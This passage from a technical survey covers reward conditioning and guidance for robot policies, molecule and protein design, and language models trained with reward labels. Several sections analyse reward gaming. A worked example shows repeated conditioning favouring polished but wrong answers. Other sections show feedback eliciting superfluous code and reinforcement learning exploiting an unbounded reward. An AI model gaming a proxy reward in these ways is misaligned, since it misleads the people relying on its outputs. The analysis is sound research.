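| Best earlier labelling method | Text prompt | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels | Text prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels | Every layer of the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Conditioning can therefore help without any new data, but the benefit varies. RECAP-style labels added nothing on the bowl task but added seven successes in 30 attempts on the key task. This experiment tested only the labelling method, not the full RECAP system.

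ALIGN changes both the labels and the way they enter the network. Earlier methods predict a progress score for each of two moments and threshold the difference to get a yes-or-no label, so small errors near the threshold flip the label. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to predict the label directly from the two moments. The training data are image pairs from ordinary demonstrations, labeled positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first. They then apply the network to images 50 frames apart, so a positive label means the robot made about as much progress as it normally does in 30 frames. They acknowledge that this measures task progress and is not a calibrated advantage.

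The second change addresses the problem Zhou and Levine found in simulation. A text label must pass through the whole vision-language network before it reaches the part that generates actions. Wang and colleagues changed only the label, keeping the image, the noisy action and the noise level fixed, and measured how consistently the predicted velocity changed. The effect was weak when the label was given as a text prompt, and strongest when it adjusted the scale, offset and strength of the computation in every layer of the action network.

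On the robots, this change in how the label enters added six successes out of 30 on the bowl task and five on the key task. Differences that small could be chance, and Wang and colleagues say their results don't establish that each part of the method helps by itself. The complete method beat plain imitation by much more, with 12 more successes out of 30 on the bowl task and 16 more on the key task.

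### Steering a frozen robot policy

Conditioning requires training the policy with advantage labels. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves an existing robot policy unchanged and steers it with the gradient of a learned value function, much as a reward model steers an image generator. Any improvement therefore can't come from further training of the policy.

They started with a vision-language-action model of 450 million parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. For each task they recorded 40 attempts by this model and trained a network of 2.7 million parameters to estimate $Q$ from the camera images, the robot's position and the next 50 actions. At each of the ten sampling steps, the method predicts the finished actions, computes how to change them to raise the estimated $Q$, and pushes the sample in that direction. It limits the size of each push.

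They tested both versions 40 times on each of six tasks that involved moving, sorting and stacking objects. Guidance raised the success rate from 60.0% (144 of 240 attempts) to 82.5% (198 of 240), with gains of 15 to 35 percentage points on every task. When the researchers changed the lighting or added a distracting object in three of the tasks, guidance raised the success rate from 34.2% to 49.2%, with 120 attempts for each version. The test measured whether the robot completed the task, so steering toward a higher learned reward clearly raised the true reward here.

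The direction of the gradient matters. On three of the tasks, Yang and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector of the same length. Success fell 13.3 points below that of the unguided policy, while the real gradient raised it by 25 points. The value network also needed both its camera input and the robot's position. On two tasks, removing the camera input put the success rate 21.3 points below that of the unguided policy, and removing the position put it 17.5 points below.

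On the three tasks where Yang and colleagues measured the changes to the actions, the typical change was only 3% to 5% of the distance between two ordinary samples from the policy. Surprisingly, such a small push can help a lot, and a random one can do a lot of harm. The random push may be harmful because it changes each of the 50 actions independently and makes the movement jerky, whereas ordinary samples are smooth movements.

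## Molecules and proteins designed for a score above the best in the data

Chemists and protein engineers often have a fixed set of designs that a lab has already measured, such as molecules with known activity. They want a design that scores higher than all of these, but measuring new designs is too slow or expensive to do during the search. An optimisation method therefore has to propose a batch of candidates from the existing data alone, and the lab tests them only at the end. This problem is called *offline black-box optimisation*.

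A method can beat the best recorded design if the parts of a design contribute separately to its score. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that is a sum of terms, each depending on a different part. If the data contain the best choice for every part, but never all in one design, a method that learns this structure can combine them.

Trabucco and colleagues warn that fitting a reward model to the data and searching for the design with the highest predicted score usually finds designs whose scores the model overestimates. Staying very close to the data avoids this problem but also rules out most improvements.

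### Generating a design from its score

In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) trained a diffusion model to generate a design from its score, then gave it a high score as input. Their method, DDOM, is a form of reward conditioning that uses the recorded measurements directly.

During training, DDOM gives more weight to designs with high scores. It sorts the designs into bins by score and multiplies each design's training loss by a weight that depends on its bin. The weights come from almost the same formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for return-conditioned policies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the weights wouldn't change the distribution of designs the network learns for each score, because designs with the same score all get the same weight. In practice, they make the network more accurate at high scores and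 less accurate at low ones.

To generate designs, DDOM sets the target value to the best score in the data, since nobody knows the highest achievable score. It uses classifier-free guidance with a weight of 2 in Ho and Salimans' convention. Guidance can overshoot its target, as it did in the toy example, so the designs can still score higher than anything in the data.

### Targets above the best score

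Krishnamoorthy and colleagues first tested the choice of target on the Branin function, a standard test function with two inputs and three equally high peaks. They generated 256 points for each target and computed their mean true value. This mean followed the target closely until the target reached the best value in the data, then dipped slightly.

They then removed the top 10% of the data and trained the model again. Some of the generated points beat everything left in the training data, so the model did extrapolate. But the mean and best values of the generated points were again highest when the target was about equal to the best remaining value, and lower when the target was above it.

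The pattern was similar on a harder task, designing superconductors described by 86 numbers. The mean score followed the target up to about the best score in the data and then levelled off. Yuan and colleagues' simulation also showed a rise that stopped at high targets, followed by a clearer fall.

The best target can also depend on how uncertain the model is. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) describes a later method, Diff-BBO, which trains several conditional diffusion models and uses their uncertainty to choose the target. Diff-BBO is meant for problems where the lab can measure new designs between rounds, and training several models takes a lot of compute.

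An earlier method, introduced in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019), raises the target gradually. It conditions a generative model on a score of *at least* some threshold, as predicted by a learned reward. Designs above a high threshold are too rare to sample directly, so the method starts with a low one. In each round it generates designs, retrains the model with more weight on those likely to pass, and sets the next threshold from the predicted scores of the latest designs. To keep the search near the original data, it also weights each design by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the current one. Brookes and colleagues tested the method on simulated protein fluorescence, with a learned reward trained on 5,000 dim proteins. Methods with nothing to keep them near the original data found proteins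 with high predicted but low true fluorescence, a problem that conditioning by adaptive sampling mostly avoided.

### Results on Design-Bench

Design-Bench is a collection of offline design tasks. For each task, the method sees only the poorer designs from a larger dataset. The benchmark rescales scores so that 0 is the worst design in the larger dataset and 1 is the best. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues used six tasks, generated 256 designs for each and reported the best one, averaged over five training runs:

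| Task | How the benchmark scores a design | Best in training data | DDOM's best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA of 8 letters that binds a protein (TF Bind 8) | Recorded measurement | 0.439 | 0.971 |
| DNA of 10 letters (TF Bind 10) | Recorded measurement | 0.467 | 0.688 |
| Body of a four-legged robot (Ant) | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.957 |
| Body of another four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.926 |
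| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.560 |
| Drug-like molecule (ChEMBL) | Learned model | 0.605 | 0.633 |

DDOM beat the best training design on every task and had the best average rank of the eight methods compared. Its average score of 0.787 was the second highest, behind 0.816 for CMA-ES, an older evolutionary search whose score on the Ant task varied enormously between runs.

On ChEMBL, DDOM scored 387,950, which seems to be about 1% above the best training molecule. The paper's raw figures list 443,000 as the best in the data, but the normalised scores fit a scale from about 293,000 to 443,000, so that figure seems to be for the best molecule in the larger dataset. On that scale, the best training molecule is at about 383,750.

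The reweighted loss helped on some tasks. It raised the Ant score from 0.888 to 0.960 but made no difference on ChEMBL. Its gain on superconductors, from 0.553 to 0.560, was much smaller than the variation between runs. Guidance seems more important, since plain conditioning gave a much lower average score than guided sampling on the superconductor task.

### Why the benchmark scores are fragile

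On two of the six tasks, superconductor and ChEMBL, the reward that rises is predicted by a learned model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On held-out data, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values is about 0.92 for superconductors but 0.71 for ChEMBL, so a difference of 0.03 on ChEMBL is weak evidence of which molecule is better. A standard random forest also can't predict a score above the highest one in its training data, so it can't identify a design that beats everything in the larger dataset.

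Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be inaccurate but accept this in exchange for a benchmark that doesn't require laboratory work. The models can also disagree with the recorded measurements. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) found this disagreement especially bad on one earlier task, and replaced the measurements in the training data with the scoring model's predictions. That makes training and testing consistent, but the method then trains on no real measurements.

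Even though TF Bind 8 has exact scores, beating its best training example is no evidence that a method works. The task covers every possible DNA sequence of eight letters, and the training data are the lower-scoring half. A sequence chosen at random therefore has about a 50% chance of beating everything in the training data, and a batch of 128 random sequences would almost certainly include several dozen that do.

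Reporting only the best of many samples also hides the average. Suppose unsteered designs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 128 designs averages about 2.6. If steering lowers the mean to −0.5 but raises the standard deviation to 1.5, the best of 128 averages about 3.4, even though the typical design is worse.

Trabucco and colleagues report both the best and the median of 128 designs. The best training designs score 0.439 on TF Bind 8 and 0.565 on Ant:

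| Method | TF Bind 8, best | TF Bind 8, median | Ant, best | Ant, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 0.927 | 0.428 | 0.876 | 0.384 |
| CMA-ES | 0.953 | 0.537 | 1.214 | −0.045 |
| Gradient ascent on a learned reward | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.973 | 0.497 | 0.944 | 0.519 |

On Ant, CMA-ES's best design scores higher than any other method's, but its median design scores lower than anything in the larger dataset. On TF Bind 8, the median score for conditioning by adaptive sampling is slightly below 0.439, which is roughly the median for random sequences. That score is still better than most of the training data, so the average score probably rose compared with a model that imitates those data. The benchmark doesn't include samples from such a model, so it can't measure that gain directly.

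The benchmark paper also seems to contain a copying error. One method's median score on Ant (0.618) is higher than its best score (0.445), which is impossible, and three of its best scores are identical to another method's.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added noise to the superconductor scores before training DDOM. With noise as large as the best score in the data, which should hide most differences between designs, DDOM's best of 256 designs still scored 79.4, compared with 74.0 for the best training design. Without added noise, its best of 256 scored 103.6. Accurate labels clearly helped, but a method trained on very poor labels could still beat the best training design on the best-of-256 measure.

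The best design in a batch is the right measure for a lab that can test the whole batch and needs only one good design. The average matters more for a lab that can run only a few tests. In both cases, the fair comparison is with an equally large batch from the unsteered model.

### Steering proteins with 200 labels

Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, make that comparison for TrpB, an enzyme in which they let 15 positions vary, and CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein in which all 119 positions could vary. They trained the base models on natural relatives of each protein, without measurements of fitness, which means activity for TrpB and brightness for CreiLOV.

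They then fitted a small reward model to 200 labelled sequences and aimed for the reward-tilted distribution in two main ways. Classifier guidance changes the rate at which the sampler makes each possible mutation, according to how much the mutation raises the predicted fitness. The other method, DAPS, repeats three steps:

1. The diffusion model turns the current noisy sequence into a complete one.
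2. A random search changes individual amino acids, favouring higher predicted fitness but staying close to that complete sequence.
3. The method adds noise again, less each time.

DAPS needs a reward model only for complete sequences, while classifier guidance needs one that also works on noisy sequences.

Yang and colleagues generated 200 sequences at each guidance strength and repeated the test with ten different sets of labels. Most guided models produced sequences with higher mean fitness but less variety than the same model without guidance. Both methods worked better than fine-tuning a protein language model on the same labels, and fine-tuning hardly helped on CreiLOV.

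These are average improvements over an unguided baseline, but the fitness values are predicted, not measured. The researchers trained a scoring model on thousands of real measurements and treated its predictions as the true fitness, both for the 200 labels and for the final designs. They tested this model only on variants close to the original protein, but the best CreiLOV designs had an average of 66 mutations, which changed more than half of the protein.

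To allow for this, they reduced the score by 1% for each mutation after 40% of the original sequence had changed. A design with 66 mutations loses about 17% of its score, which is a small reduction if the protein might not fold at all. Yang and colleagues recommend using the results to compare methods rather than to judge the designs themselves.

Guidance also did better than sampling without it in a simulated campaign with 100 new labels per round. But the results depended heavily on the guidance strength, and a real lab wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

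### ProteinGuide's computer tests

*ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) is a similar method that works with many existing protein models, including those that fill in masked amino acids. At each step of masked diffusion, the base model gives a probability for each amino acid at a masked position, and ProteinGuide raises the probability of those that make the desired property more likely. Only one position changes at a time, so the number of options to check grows in proportion to the protein's length.

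With exact predictions and a guidance strength of 1, this samples from the conditional distribution. But Xiong and colleagues used strengths of 10 and 100 in several tests. A strength of 100 is meant to multiply a sequence's probability by the predicted chance of success raised to the 100th power, so a sequence with a 99% chance gets nearly 14,000 times as much weight as one with a 90% chance. The samples can differ even from this sharper distribution, as He and colleagues showed for strong guidance on tokens.

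One set of tests aimed for scores above the best in the data for three proteins, with 2,000 labels each. The researchers steered sampling toward scores of at least some threshold, which they set at or below the average label. A high threshold gave too weak a signal early in sampling, because when most of a sequence is masked, the reward model predicts roughly the average whatever the few visible amino acids are. Some designs still had predicted scores above anything in the data, so strong guidance toward a modest target can produce designs with predicted scores well above that target.

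Guidance had a higher success rate on all three proteins than unguided samples, filtered samples or a fine-tuned model. But the scores again came from a learned model. It had the same architecture as the reward model used for steering, and the two were trained on overlapping data, so they may make some of the same mistakes. For one protein, the rank correlation between the scoring model and the held-out measurements was only 0.59.

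Another test started from 1,098 measured variants of a protein that detects lead and aimed to increase its response to lead while reducing its response to zinc. According to a learned model, 75% of the guided designs met both goals, compared with only 16% of the 100 most promising sequences selected from 1,000 unguided ones. Selection does poorly here because the base model rarely produces suitable designs.

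### Guided designs measured in the lab

Xiong and colleagues also tested guidance with real measurements. They worked on an adenine base editor, a protein that changes single letters of DNA, and redesigned an 86-amino-acid region of a natural enzyme with very little editing activity. To measure activity, they put the editors into bacteria with a broken antibiotic-resistance gene. A working editor repairs the gene, so its bacteria survive the antibiotic. The score, called log enrichment, is positive if an editor becomes more common with the antibiotic than without it.

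The experiment had two rounds:

1. Two base models generated about 1,000 sequences each without guidance, and the lab measured them all. After removing unclear results, the researchers had 132 active sequences and 1,406 inactive ones. They trained a simple classifier on these to predict whether a sequence was active.
2. The classifier guided the same two models, with otherwise identical sampling settings. The lab measured 944 guided designs from each.

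The mean log enrichment rose from −0.28 for the unguided sequences to 0.66 for the guided ones. Neither doubt about the benchmark scores applies to this result, because it is an average over all the measured designs and the reward is a measurement.

Log enrichment measures each editor relative to the rest of its batch, so the same editor would get a lower score in a batch full of good editors. To put the two rounds on a common scale, the researchers included 112 sequences from the first round in the second and used them to convert the scores.

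The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required guidance, because the second round contained only guided designs and the 112 repeated sequences. A batch of unguided sequences selected by the same classifier would probably also have scored above −0.28. In the computer tests, such filtering worked well when the base model produced good designs fairly often, but here fewer than one in ten of the clearly classified sequences from the first round were active.

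The guided batch also contained editors more active than any in the first round. The researchers individually tested two of the best against editors from earlier *directed evolution*, in which a lab repeatedly mutates a protein and keeps the best variants. The better of the two was more active in bacteria than an editor that had taken seven rounds of directed evolution, but less active than one that had taken eight.

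## Language models trained with reward labels

A language model can take its target reward as text. In *conditional training*, a reward model or classifier scores each passage of training text, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" token before it, depending on the score. The language model then learns to predict the text in the usual way. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token and the model continues.

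The "good" token stands for any score above a threshold, rather than one exact value, so by the covariance argument, exact samples score at least as high on average as the training text as a whole.

### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used these tokens from the very start of training. Their models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and learned from 3.32 billion tokens. Each sentence or line of code got its own label. There were three separate tasks:

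| Task | What gives the score |
|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | A toxicity classifier |
| Avoid revealing personal information | A detector of names, email addresses and similar details |
| Follow the PEP8 style guide for Python code | A program that checks the rules |

On the first task, the average toxicity score of the samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. To estimate how much capability the model lost, Korbak and colleagues measured its KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They also compared four other ways of using the same scores, such as discarding low-scoring documents or giving high-scoring text more weight. Conditional training was the only method that was never beaten on both measures by another method in any of the three tasks.

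Conditional training did little harm to performance on ordinary text. The conditional model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, though its samples were less varied. The harm was greater for code, where the conditional model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one, and filtering did at least as well as conditional training.

Using the labels from the start of training also helped. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 when the labels appeared throughout training and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half.

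The same scorers labelled the training text and scored the samples, so these results show a rise in the measured reward. For PEP8, the measured reward is close to the true one, but a toxicity classifier can be wrong. The models also remained open to attack, as every model's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of searching for prompts that provoke bad text.

### Sorting outputs and repeating

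A year earlier, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had applied reward tokens to a model that was already trained. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Generate text from many prompts, score it and add it to a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and divide it into equal groups, usually five, each with its own token.
3. Train the model to produce each text given its prompt and its group's token, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

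After the first round, the new text comes from the model conditioned on the token for the best group.

The main test used GPT-2 and prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. Training with reward labels cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for proximal policy optimisation. The text stayed fairly natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 11.3 to 12.5, compared with 14.3 for proximal policy optimisation.

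A commercial toxicity classifier supplied both the reward and these toxicity figures, so the human ratings are a useful check. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They found it less toxic than text from proximal policy optimisation in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, so on these prompts people didn't notice the advantage the classifier measured.

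Repetition matters because, with five equal groups, conditioning on the best one multiplies the probability of any output by at most five in a single round. The next round selects from outputs that are already better. When Lu and colleagues drew all the new text from the original model instead, the chance of a toxic continuation on their validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

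Training on only the best group lowered that chance further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the few texts in that group.

### The label as evidence

The model has only learned which texts tended to follow the token "good", not to treat it as an instruction. Ideally, the trained model's probability for each output is the output's original probability multiplied by its chance of getting the label, then normalised. This follows from Bayes' rule, as with return-conditioned policies, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models. An output becomes more likely if it tended to get the label, for whatever reason.

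Suppose a model answers questions, and a classifier that likes polished writing labels the answers:

| Kind of answer | Share before | Chance of "good" | Share given "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30% | 60% | 39% |
| Correct, polished | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Wrong, polished | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 10% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 46%, the overall chance of "good". Asking for "good" raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 57%, so the label is useful. But asking for "good" also raises the share of polished answers from 30% to 52% and makes wrong but polished answers more common.

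Now repeat the process. In each round, the model generates answers from "good", the classifier labels them afresh, and the model learns the new distribution exactly:

| Rounds | Labelled "good" | Correct | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| 2 | 72% | 57% | 63% |
| 3 | 74% | 53% | 70% |
| 10 | 79% | 37% | 95% |

The measured reward rises every time. The true reward rises at first but ends below its starting point, because the classifier doesn't distinguish correct polished answers from wrong ones.

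Luo and colleagues found that real labels also elicited incidental features. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers paired with written feedback from GPT-5-nano. When the requested feedback called the answer "correct" but mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers to a set of maths problems contained code, compared with 22.7% when the requested feedback was pure praise. Accuracy was also lower, at 53.9% instead of 68.5%.

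When they repeated the loop, praise for being concise also made answers shorter each round and training unstable, probably because short answers earned more of this praise, which shortened the next answers further. Removing feedback about length fixed this.

Prompting this model for harsh criticism cut its accuracy to 17.1%, so it didn't ignore its label the way some robot policies do. A standard chat version of Qwen, without this training, scored between 76% and 78% whatever feedback the prompt told it to expect. The feedback wording therefore affected accuracy because of the answers it was paired with in training.

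Praise raised accuracy much less than criticism lowered it, because the base model already scored 63.8%. With perfectly accurate feedback, the ideal conditional model would correctly answer every question that the base model ever answers correctly. The trained model probably fell well short of that, since repeating the loop raised its accuracy to 76.5%. The loop raised the average score across five maths benchmarks from 28.8% to 38.7%. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same feedback model.

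Labels can also be wrong. If a safety classifier mistakenly marks ordinary source code as harmful, a model trained with a "harmful" token partly learns to associate that token with source code. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a related risk with written feedback, which is that a model trained to act on critiques may follow incorrect ones too.

### Labels in recent pretraining

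In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled harmful text during pretraining to make a model safer. They used the more severe of two scorers' scores to miss less harmful text, at the risk of more false alarms. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a warning token inserted at random positions in harmful passages. When the model writes, the sampler keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token.

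Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. About 8% succeeded when the warning token appeared in pretraining, and about 30% when it appeared only in later fine-tuning. The token may not explain the whole difference, because their pretraining data also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Those changes alone lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

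In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used labels to improve capability. They had a language model grade documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before each document. Labelling the maths and code documents raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7 for a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The baseline model could be prompted with the same labels, so the gain doesn't come from the wording of the prompt.

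The results were less clear for a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. After more training on maths documents, it scored 87.5 with labels and 78.3 without on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It had scored 92.1 before that extra training, so the labels only reduced the drop. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the model scored lower with labels (55.3) than without (60.0).

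Replacing the five labels with short written critiques raised the average further in one test, from 53.1 to 55.7. In another test, critiques lowered the MBPP score. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the grading criteria, which measured general writing quality rather than whether code was correct.

Reward labels seem to help mainly when the user prompts the model with a high-reward label. Without a label in the prompt, Cui and colleagues' model scored about the same as the baseline. This may explain why *Beyond URLs* (2025), which tested its models with an empty label, found that coarse quality labels made no noticeable difference to pretraining speed. Fine-grained quality labels did help in that paper, where a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion.

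A model that always sees a label may also learn less about judging text for itself. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short excerpt. One remedy is to train on some unlabelled text. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of their segments unlabelled, which slightly improved capability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with their web addresses and drops the labels near the end of training. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%.

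*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) teaches a model to predict a judgement from a text, whereas conditional training teaches it to predict a text from a judgement. The method inserts short comments into about 10% of the documents, each judging the text before it against a written set of values. The resulting models resisted attempts to provoke harmful answers better than models trained without the comments.

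### Combining labels for a new reward

A "good" token fixes the reward before training. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, label outputs with several measurable properties instead, and let the user choose a reward for those properties later. Suppose the model has written the tokens $x_{<t}$ and is choosing the next one, $x_t$. If the unguided model finishes the output, the expected reward is

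$$Q(x_t) = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(x_t \mid y, x_{<t})}{\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $y$ is a possible set of final properties and $r(y)$ its reward. By Bayes' rule, the fraction shows how much more likely the properties $y$ become once the model has chosen $x_t$.

If rewards are positive, multiplying each token's probability by $Q$, the expected final reward after that token, and normalising gives the reward-weighted distribution exactly. The expected reward after one token is the normalising constant for the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the token probabilities are multiplied together, leaving each sequence weighted by its final reward.

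The sum covers too many property sets to compute. Peysakhovich and Berman instead take a small sample $Y$ of property sets from real examples and standardise their rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing $A(y)$ for the standardised reward, they add the following term to the log-probability of each token:

$$\frac{w}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} A(y)\,\big[\log \pi(x_t \mid y, x_{<t}) - \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

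The standardised rewards sum to zero, so the unconditional terms cancel. The method therefore compares what the model would generate for good properties with what it would generate for bad ones, much like contrastive guidance for robots.

For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely without guidance, and $Y$ contains one good and one bad property set. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.8 given the good set and 0.2 given the bad one. With $w = 1$, guidance makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of the first token, so its probability rises from 50% to 80%. With $w = 2$, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%.

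If the properties change each token's probability only slightly, the difference of logarithms is close to one less than the fraction in the formula for $Q$. If $Y$ also reflects the properties the current output is likely to end up with, the added term is about $w$ times the token's advantage, so the method tilts each token's probability according to that token's expected effect on the final reward.

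The approximation can fail in several ways:

- **Large differences.** The average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. With positive weights, the method therefore underrates a token that is much more likely for some properties than for others. Standardised rewards include negative weights, so the error can then go either way.
- **Outcomes that are no longer possible.** The sample $Y$ ignores what the model has written so far. If a molecule already contains chlorine, property sets without chlorine still count in full, although the model's predictions for them now mean little.
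- **Too few property sets.** With only two, the standardised rewards are always 1 and −1, even if both sets are poor.

To limit the damage, Peysakhovich and Berman allow only tokens from the most likely 95% of the unguided model's distribution.

### Molecules for 24 new rewards

The method was tested on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that writes molecules as strings of text. The model was trained on about 10 billion tokens of molecules with lists of their properties, such as weight and number of rings. The 24 rewards were chosen after training, and each combines one to four properties, for example by keeping weight near a target while lowering another property.

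The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is the unguided model's average reward and 1 is the reward for the best combination of properties, which the researchers worked out by inspection:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2 property sets | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance, 8 property sets | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 property sets | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
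| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Asking for the best combination directly | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 property sets did about as well as 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which must be repeated for each new reward. With two property sets, guidance lowered the reward below the unguided average in four of the 24 cases.

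Reinforcement learning has a high mean partly because a few of the rewards have no upper limit. One of them keeps rising with molecular weight, and on that reward the trained model scored 2.84 with valid molecules very unlike those in the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether this counts as reward hacking. The rewards are also simple formulas. The one for low toxicity depends only on the molecule's weight, how readily it dissolves in fat, and whether it contains halogens such as chlorine.

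When the user knows the best combination of properties, asking for it directly usually works better than guidance. Asking directly did worse for four rewards, which are highest for combinations that are rare in the data. For one of these, it scored −0.14, while guidance with 64 property sets scored 0.59.

Guidance needs a separate prediction for each set of properties at every token, so using 64 sets takes about as much computation as generating 64 molecules. The paper compares guidance with best-of-4 selection but not with best-of-64, which would be the fairer test because it uses a similar amount of computation. The experiments also don't show how well the method would work on ordinary text. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules because the qualities in standard language datasets, such as helpfulness and humour, rarely conflict.

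### Training the model to imitate its guided version

To avoid this drawback, Peysakhovich and Berman also trained the unguided model to match the guided model's probabilities for every token, using eight property sets. After only 50 steps, they switched to ordinary reinforcement learning. The median reward rose much faster than with reinforcement learning alone, probably because reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole molecule, while the guided model provides a full set of probabilities at every token.

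With longer imitation, the model stopped improving soon after the first steps and eventually broke down. Alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning worked for some rewards early on but was generally unstable. Peysakhovich and Berman think the instability arose because the guidance model had learned from the original molecules, so its predictions became outdated as reinforcement learning changed the main model's output.
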